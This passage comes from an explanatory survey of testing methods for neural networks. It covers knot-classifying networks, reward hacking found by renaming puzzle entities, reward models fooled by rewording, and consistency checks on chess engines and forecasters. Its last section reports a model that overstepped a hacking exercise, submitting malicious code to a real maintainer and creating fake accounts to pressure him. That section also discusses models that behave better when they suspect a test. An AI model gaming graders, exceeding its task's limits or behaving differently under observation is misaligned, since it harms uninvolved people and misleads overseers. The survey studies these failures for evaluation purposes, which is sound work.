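The matrices therefore contained other information that was sufficient for the task. This does not show that the first network used it, because the second one was trained separately. The other information may not have been topological. In one of the links, the Whitehead link, the two loops can swap places without cutting, so a thorough simulation should give both the same range of writhes. The simulated ranges clearly differed because the stiff loops rarely moved far from their starting arrangement. Beda and colleagues describe this as a bias in the data.

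### Smoothing a curve until the answer changes

In their most direct test, Mihajlovic and Michieletto took unknots from GEOKNOT that the simulation-trained networks had misclassified as trefoils. A program gradually smoothed each curve into a simple loop. At every step, they checked the Alexander polynomial and recorded the probability that the network assigned to "unknot".

They show two examples, one for a network that uses coordinates and one for a network that uses writhe matrices. In both, the network's output switched from "trefoil" to "unknot" when the total writhe fell below about 3.

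Each curve was an unknot throughout, so these networks do not compute a knot invariant. Each curve also serves as its own control. But the networks' answers had to switch at some point, since the researchers started with curves that the networks got wrong and ended with simple loops that they got right. The point where each switch happened is the useful information, and the similar values of writhe at those points suggest a threshold.

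Two curves are not enough to establish that threshold. Smoothing also removes crossings, changes the size of the curve and makes the knot easier to recognise, so any of these could have caused the switch. A larger test could smooth several hundred curves, including trefoils, and record every feature when the answer changes. If the writhe at that point was nearly always about 3 while the size and number of crossings varied widely, writhe would be the likely cause. Running the test in reverse, by adding coils to unknots that the network classifies correctly, would also help.

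Beda and colleagues ran something closer to a sensitivity test. They added random noise to the positions of the points, which can push one strand through another and so change the link. The writhe-matrix network's accuracy fell to chance once the noise had a standard deviation of 2 units (about two bead widths), while the coordinate network's accuracy fell much more slowly. They considered this consistent with the writhe-matrix network having learned features sensitive to topology.

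The network's failure under noise is weak evidence, because noise scrambles the writhe matrix whether or not it changes the link's type, so a network that relied on a shortcut would fail too. When the noise does change the type, the old label is also wrong. A proper sensitivity test would determine the type of each new link and check whether the network predicts it.

### Is GEOKNOT simply harder?

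The study is hard to interpret mainly because networks trained on GEOKNOT also did badly, scoring 49.9 per cent with coordinates and 67.2 per cent with writhe matrices. If shortcuts in the simulated data were the only problem, training on curves with few shortcuts should have helped. GEOKNOT curves are also more tangled than simulated ones, so even a network that had learned something real about knots might fail on them. Mihajlovic and Michieletto consider this possibility but think the lack of shortcuts is the main reason for the poor results.

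They do show that the task is possible with the same input. The second Vassiliev invariant can be approximated from the writhe matrix as

Σ Ωᵢₖ Ωⱼₗ, summed over all i < j < k < l.

On GEOKNOT curves, this sum averaged −0.07 for unknots and 0.72 for trefoils, and it was enough to classify about 98.3 per cent of them correctly. (The exact invariant is 0 for the unknot and 1 for the trefoil. The approximation leaves out a second term, so unlike the exact invariant it can change when the curve is deformed.)

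The writhe matrix therefore contains nearly all the information needed, and so do the coordinates, because the matrix can be calculated from them. GEOKNOT curves are not too tangled to classify from these inputs, but a small network may still have been unable to learn the rule from about 1,600 training curves. For 100 segments, the sum has about 3.9 million terms, each a product of two entries, whereas total writhe only adds up the entries. Sleiman and colleagues used 100,000 curves for each knot. Training on 10,000 and then 100,000 GEOKNOT curves per knot would show whether more data helps.

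The existing curves could also help show whether a network fails because it relies on writhe or because the curves are difficult. The tester would divide GEOKNOT's unknots into low-writhe and high-writhe groups, matched for number of crossings. A simulation-trained network that relies on writhe should do well on the low-writhe group and much worse than chance on the high-writhe group, since it would call most of the high-writhe unknots trefoils. A network that cannot handle tangled curves should do about equally badly on both groups.

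The evidence so far is strong enough to reject the claim that the tested networks had learned a knot invariant, but not to establish that total writhe was their main shortcut, especially for the networks that distinguish five or more knots. The original accuracy figures still hold for curves like those in the simulations. Mihajlovic and Michieletto point out that this accuracy is useful in itself, because real polymers and proteins face similar physical constraints. They also say their results do not show that networks cannot learn knot topology.

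### Training a network to map equivalent knots together

The networks in these studies learned to predict labels, so they could use any feature that correlated with the labels. Halverson and Ruehle (2025), in *Learning Topological Invariance*, instead trained networks to give every version of a knot the same internal representation. They wrote each knot as a braid word, a list of integers that records how neighbouring strands cross in a braid whose ends are joined. A known set of changes to these lists, including the Markov moves, can turn any version of a knot into any other, as Reidemeister moves do for knot diagrams. They generated 50,000 knots with 20 versions of each.

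The approach is called *contrastive learning*. In one form, each training example has three parts: a braid word A, another version P of the same knot, and a braid word N for a different knot. If f(A) is the network's code for A, the training minimises

max(‖f(A) − f(P)‖² − ‖f(A) − f(N)‖² + κ, 0).

This pulls the codes for A and P together and pushes the code for N away, until the distance from A to N exceeds the distance from A to P by a margin set by κ. A second version pulls all the codes for one knot towards their average and pushes the averages for different knots apart. Without the push, the network could succeed by giving every knot the same code. So the training rewards both the stability and the sensitivity that a tester would look for.

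Halverson and Ruehle kept half of the knots out of training. In their plots of ten of these held-out knots, different versions of the same knot still clustered together, though a little less tightly than for knots used in training.

They also trained a larger network, a Transformer, to read any version of a knot and write out one chosen version of it. New knots had no chosen version to compare with, so they checked whether the output had the same hyperbolic volume as the input. The volumes matched 92.4 per cent of the time for 30-letter braid words scrambled by ten random moves. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of scrambling moves rose from 5 to 20. Networks trained with only five moves lost 0 to 9 percentage points of accuracy when tested with 10 to 20 moves, depending on the length of the braid word.

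A network that merely copied its input would pass the volume check every time. It would be more convincing to show that the network writes the same output for all 20 versions of a new knot. Each test set also contained only 25 knots, so the scores are less precise than you would expect from the number of braid words.

Clustering can be misleading too. Halverson and Ruehle found that the codes from an untrained Transformer were well clustered by knot, because ten scrambling moves leave much of a braid word unchanged. To show that training has taught a network to recognise equivalent knots, a tester would need to scramble the braid words so heavily that an untrained network no longer groups them by knot.

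These results cannot be compared directly with those on GEOKNOT, because a braid word is a very different input from a curve in space. *On the Learnability of Knot Invariants* (2025) compares how well networks predict invariants from different representations of a knot, and Halverson and Ruehle cite it as evidence that braid words work best. They plan to try contrastive learning on curves in space, and the resulting networks could then be tested on GEOKNOT.

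## Using the tests to detect reward hacking and to check answers nobody can grade

The knot researchers knew the type of every knot they tested. For many other tasks, the only grader is another model or a program that checks part of what matters, and some tasks have no grader at all. Transforming the inputs can still expose errors in these cases, because the correct answers to the original and transformed inputs must be related in a known way.

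### Rules that survive a change of names

Developers train many reasoning models with *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. A program checks each answer, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers that pass. If the check is incomplete, the model can earn the reward without doing the task, which is called *reward hacking*.

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) looked for reward hacking using puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars, and labels every train eastbound or westbound. The model must write a short logical rule that explains the labels. Suppose train0 has a red car and is eastbound, while train1 has a blue car and is westbound. "A train is eastbound if it has a red car" is a good answer, whereas "train0 is eastbound and train1 is westbound" only repeats the labels.

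A correct rule can take many forms, so graders usually check whether an answer labels the given trains correctly. Both answers pass this *extensional* check. *Isomorphic perturbation testing* adds a second check on a copy of the puzzle with new names. Train0 and its car become t1 and c1, train1 and its car become t2 and c2, and the colours stay the same. The rule about red cars still labels t1 eastbound, but the list fails because it has no entry for t1. Any answer that passes the first check but fails the second counts as a shortcut.

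The tests in earlier sections run the model again on every variant. Here the model answers once, and the tester checks that answer against both the original puzzle and a renamed version. Because the model answers only once and never sees the renamed version, a failure cannot come from random variation between runs or from the renamed puzzle being harder to read. The method needs only the final answer, but that answer must be something the tester can apply to a new input, such as a rule or a program.

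Helff and colleagues used 1,000 puzzles in four tiers of difficulty. The table shows some of the results. Its last column is the sum of the correct rules and the shortcuts, which is the score the extensional check alone would have given.

| Model | Shortcuts, all 1,000 puzzles | Shortcuts, hardest 250 | Correct rules, hardest 250 | Extensional score, hardest 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
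| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 84 | 59 | 44% | 68% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 | 18 | 23% | 30% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 8% | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 | 184 | 3% | 77% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 13 | 7 | 2% | 5% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 0 | 2% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 1% | 1% |

(The paper gives 84 for GPT-5 mini at high effort, but its counts for the four tiers add up to 83.)

On the hardest puzzles, the extensional check would have ranked GPT-5 nano first and GPT-5 third among the GPT-5 models, although GPT-5 found a correct rule for half of the puzzles and nano for almost none. With more computing time to reason, GPT-5 mini produced more correct rules but also more shortcuts. Some shortcuts were disguised. For example, one GPT-5 answer looks like a general rule, that a train is eastbound if it has one of several cars, but it lists those cars by name.

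Helff and colleagues conclude that only models trained on verifiable rewards produce shortcuts, because none of the models they classed as lacking that training did. This comparison alone is weaker evidence than it seems. They had to presume how OpenAI trained its models. The Ministral models also produced no shortcuts, but only about half of their answers were valid logical statements. Two OLMo-3 models that did train on verifiable rewards produced no shortcuts either. The difference between OLMo-3 32B and OLMo-3.1 32B is stronger evidence, because OLMo-3.1 32B had the same kind of training for longer.

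The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on the train puzzles for about 500 steps. One copy earned its reward from the extensional check and the other from the check on renamed puzzles, and everything else was the same. When the extensional check set the reward, the two checks gave similar scores until about step 250. After that, the extensional score kept rising while the score on renamed puzzles levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of a maximum of 10. When the check on renamed puzzles set the reward, the gap stayed near zero.

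*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes a disagreement over whether such training amplifies hacking or a model inherits any hacking from before the training. The two OLMo runs began from the same model, so they support the view that training amplifies hacking, at least when the grader has a consistent blind spot. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports similar damage on a different task, where a model learned from a weakened grader while an exact grader scored every output. In every repetition with one of the weakened graders, the model's true score ended below that of a model trained on exact rewards, though the difference was not always significant.

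Helff and colleagues tested only train puzzles and leave open whether the results extend to mathematics or other kinds of reasoning. Renaming catches only shortcuts that depend on names. A model could describe each eastbound train by its full set of colours and lengths and join the descriptions with "or". That answer still just lists the eastbound trains, but it would pass the test after any renaming. Detecting it would require testing the answer on new trains with known labels.

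### Reward models that react to wording

No program can check whether a reply to an open-ended question is helpful. Developers therefore train a *reward model* to predict which replies people would prefer, and use its scores as the reward when they train a language model. If the reward model relies on a shortcut, the language model can learn to exploit that shortcut.

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested ten leading reward models with 28 transformations. It started from RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each come with a better and a worse response. It rewrote the prompt, the responses or both, and checked whether the reward model still ranked the better response first. Random guessing would be right half the time.

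The test compares rankings, not scores, because an altered response may deserve a different score. For example, putting ten quotation marks on each side of a response doesn't change its meaning but makes it uglier. If both responses get the same quotation marks, neither gains an advantage, so their ranking should not change.

All the reward models lost accuracy, in many cases falling below 50 per cent on the more adversarial transformations. One of these adds the comment "bad" after every line of the correct program and "good" after every line of the wrong one. In the mathematics problems, every correct solution happened to give its final answer in a box and every wrong one gave it under a heading, so a model could tell them apart by format alone. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell in one case from over 95 per cent to 73. Of the seven reward models that output a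 score directly, the most accurate one on the original data was no longer the most accurate under 18 of the 28 transformations.

As a remedy, Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give similar scores to a response y and a paraphrase ỹ of it. For a prompt x and a human score s, the training minimises the average of

(R(x, y) − s)² + α(R(x, y) − R(x, ỹ))²,

where R is the model's score and α, which they set to 10, controls how much agreement between the two versions matters. The table compares this model with one trained in the standard way. The figures are percentages of pairs ranked correctly, and the drops are in percentage points.

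| Type of prompt | Standard: original | Standard: transformed | Standard: drop | Remedy: original | Remedy: transformed | Remedy: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 15.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 | 7.9 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6 | 54.1 | 16.6 | 66.4 | 57.7 | 8.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 9.2 | 78.9 | 73.1 | 5.8 |
| Code and mathematics | 86.6 | 65.9 | 20.7 | 84.9 | 69.1 | 15.8 |

The drop shrinks in every row, but partly because accuracy on the original pairs fell. For difficult chat, 4.2 points of the reduction came from that loss and only 3.6 from better rankings of transformed pairs. On safety prompts, the remedy made the model worse on both original and transformed pairs. The model did rank transformed pairs better on the other three types, and most of that improvement came from transformations it had not trained on. For difficult chat, the drop for paraphrases themselves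 hardly changed.

Wu and colleagues also used each reward model to pick the best of 64 responses from a language model. Llama-3-70B, acting as judge, preferred the more stable reward model's picks in up to 59 per cent of comparisons. It had also written the paraphrases, so a human comparison would be more convincing. Only small manual checks support the assumption that the paraphrases kept the original meaning.

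### Finding mistakes that no person could spot

Chess programs have long played better than any person, so nobody can reliably say whether a program's assessment of a position is right. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed testing such systems with rules of the form

P(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Q(y₁, …, yₙ).

Even when nobody knows the correct answers to a set of inputs, we may know that if the inputs have relation P, the correct answers must have relation Q. As in metamorphic testing, a model whose answers break Q must then be wrong at least once. Fluri and colleagues tried this method on chess, forecasting and legal decisions.

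The orientation of a chessboard matters only because pawns move in one direction and castling depends on where the pieces started. Without pawns or castling, a rotated or reflected position is equally good for the player. Fluri and colleagues generated 200,000 such positions and had Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any person, evaluate several orientations of each on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The evaluations differed by more than 0.05 for 20.2 per cent of positions and by more than 0.5 for 0.09 per cent, or about 180 positions. Since every orientation of a position has the same true value, at least one evaluation of each of those 180 was off by more than 0.25.

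Failures fell only slowly as computing power increased. When the program searched eight times as many continuations, failures fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Deliberately searching for bad positions found up to nine times as many serious failures as random sampling.

One of the forecasting checks used quantities that can move in only one direction, such as the men's 100-metre record, which can't get slower. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5-turbo 50 questions about such quantities, each for five different years between 2025 and 2040. GPT-4's predictions were badly out of order on 16 per cent of the questions, and GPT-3.5-turbo's on 42 per cent.

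In a test on legal decisions, GPT-3.5-turbo was given the records of 1,560 criminal suspects and asked whether to grant each one bail. The researchers then made each record better or worse, for example by changing the number of earlier crimes. In 78 cases (5 per cent), the model denied bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one.

A violation does not show which answer is wrong. The model may have been wrong to deny bail to the first suspect, wrong to grant it to the second, or both. A chess tester could compare the model's evaluations of all eight orientations of a board and distrust the one that differs, but the other seven might share an error. Contradictions therefore give a minimum error rate, as in the label-free bound derived earlier, but not a maximum.

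A paraphrased forecasting question that describes a slightly different event is a broken variant, so a contradiction between the two forecasts isn't evidence of an error. Contradictions are also hard to interpret when forecasts influence what they predict. If people act on the forecast they hear, either of two contradictory forecasts could come true if it were the one they heard.

### Forecasts that contradict each other

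Researchers have since applied these tests mainly to forecasts, because the true outcome may be years away. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) checks forecasts against ten rules of probability. One is that the probability of A, multiplied by the probability of B given A, must equal the probability of both A and B.

They measured a contradiction by the profit that someone could be sure of making by betting against the forecasts. If a forecaster gives probability p to an event and q to its opposite, the measure is

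−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

The score is zero when p + q = 1. For 0.5 and 0.6 it is about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues took as the threshold for a failure. The sum of 0.89 and 0.01 also misses 1 by 0.1, but the score is about 0.06 because an error near certainty costs a bettor more money. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed this check on more than half of the pairs.

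Such checks might predict a forecaster's accuracy before anyone knows the outcome. Paleka and colleagues compared the results of these checks with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between a forecast and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Forecasters that more often broke the rule for conditional probabilities tended to have worse Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.92 on questions from prediction markets and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. For the rule about opposites, the correlation was 0.60 on the market questions and −0.36 on the news questions. Some of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

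When Paleka and colleagues adjusted forecasts to satisfy one consistency rule, the forecasts did better on that rule but did not reliably do better on the other rules or predict real outcomes more accurately. They also point out that a forecaster can pass three of the ten checks by answering 50 per cent to every question.

A fixed list of rules can miss contradictions that involve many forecasts at once. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) suggests using Bruno de Finetti's theorem that a set of probabilities is consistent if and only if no combination of bets against it guarantees a profit. A computer can search for the combination with the largest guaranteed profit. Suppose a model gives 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain. Someone who bets half a unit against each gains 0.3 on one bet and loses 0.2 on the other whatever the weather, for a certain profit of 0.1. If the largest guaranteed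 profit is zero, no further test of the same answers can find a contradiction, though Andrews stresses that the model's beliefs can still be terrible.

Newer models still have this problem. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) found many contradictions in a forecaster that combined GPT-5.1 with web search. They trained a smaller model to read the forecasts and reasoning for a group of related questions and revise the forecasts together. The table compares this method with others. Each figure is a percentage change from the original forecasts, and negative figures are improvements.

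| Method | Brier score | Probabilities that should add up to 1 but do not | Probabilities in an impossible order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3 | −86.1 | −82.5 |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6 | −41.5 | −53.5 |
| Moving forecasts to a consistent set by calculation | −2.8 | −100 | −100 |
| Revision by a language model without this training | +4.0 | −100 | −100 |

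The last method removed every contradiction but made the forecasts less accurate. The trained model improved the Brier score by 9.3 per cent with access to the reasoning and by 2.7 per cent without it, so most of its gain came from the evidence behind the forecasts.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports a more favourable result, with excellent consistency from most of the models it tested. Its checks compare outcomes of a single event, such as the price of bitcoin ending the year above $200,000 or above $220,000. Ordering the probabilities of such outcomes correctly is probably easier than giving consistent answers to questions asked separately.

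### When rewording makes a scene look like a test

Testers also want to know how a model behaves, for example whether it stays within the limits of its task. To test this, they can describe the same scenario in several ways, changing the names and details but keeping the same permitted actions. A refusal may be the right response here, although it counted as a failure on the scrambled competition problems.

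Rewording a scene can also change how much it looks like a test, and a model that suspects a test may behave better. Suppose that under one wording a model suspects a test in 10 per cent of runs and breaks the rules in 60 per cent, while under another it suspects a test in 70 per cent and breaks the rules in 20 per cent. If it always behaves well when suspicious and breaks the rules two-thirds of the time otherwise, suspicion explains the whole difference (0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6 and 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.2), and the second wording has not made the model any safer in real use.

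The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, faced a version of this problem after an incident in July 2026. It had given Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

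During the attack, Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character, so it may have acted on a mistaken belief that the maintainer wasn't real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this explanation by replaying the incident with simulated tools and no internet access. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its working history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the code, removed misleading words such as "persona", and added between 0 and 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet was real. They ran the replay 25 times with each of nine versions of the summary.

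If the model had attacked only because it was mistaken, correcting the mistake should have stopped it. But with all 16 statements in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs, though the true rate could still be as low as about 89 per cent. When the researchers asked it directly, about four of the statements were enough for it to usually answer that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in only three of 25 runs. The model could therefore respond to the summary, but the facts about the maintainer did not change what it did.

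For some of the other models, the result depended on the exact question. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that a real person would be harmed. When asked instead whether the maintainer was real, only three showed a clear gap between answer and action. A tester who reports such a gap should try several questions.

A summary that states 16 times that someone is real may itself look suspicious. If Mythos 5 had stopped, it would have been hard to tell whether it did so because of the harm or because it recognised a test. It may instead have continued because it recognised that the replay was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues think this did not much affect their findings on Mythos 5, but they left GPT-6 Astra out of the main analysis because it recognised the simulation so often.

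They also ran 100 new simulated scenarios, each with a different hacking exercise and a tempting outside target. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 per cent and the later Claude Opus 5.5 in none. These results show that the July attack was not a quirk of one transcript, and they are better evidence than many rewordings of a single scenario would be.

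The low rates are harder to interpret than the high ones. Mythos 5 suggested in only 2 per cent of runs that it might be in an alignment test (a test of its conduct), while the newer Claude models did so much more often. The newer models' better behaviour could reflect better values or better detection of tests, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot separate the two. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its attacks may overstate what it would do on the real internet. The researchers still advise evaluators to treat bad conduct as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation, because Mythos 5 said the same about a real person.

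A tester can treat how much a prompt looks like a test as a separate variable. For each wording, the tester records how often the model mentions a test and asks it afterwards what it thought the task was for, then compares the model's behavior across wordings that raise similar levels of suspicion. Comparing runs of the same wording in which the model did and did not suspect a test is less reliable, because whatever makes the model cautious in one run may also make it think of tests. The model's written reasoning may also leave out a suspicion that affected its behavior.
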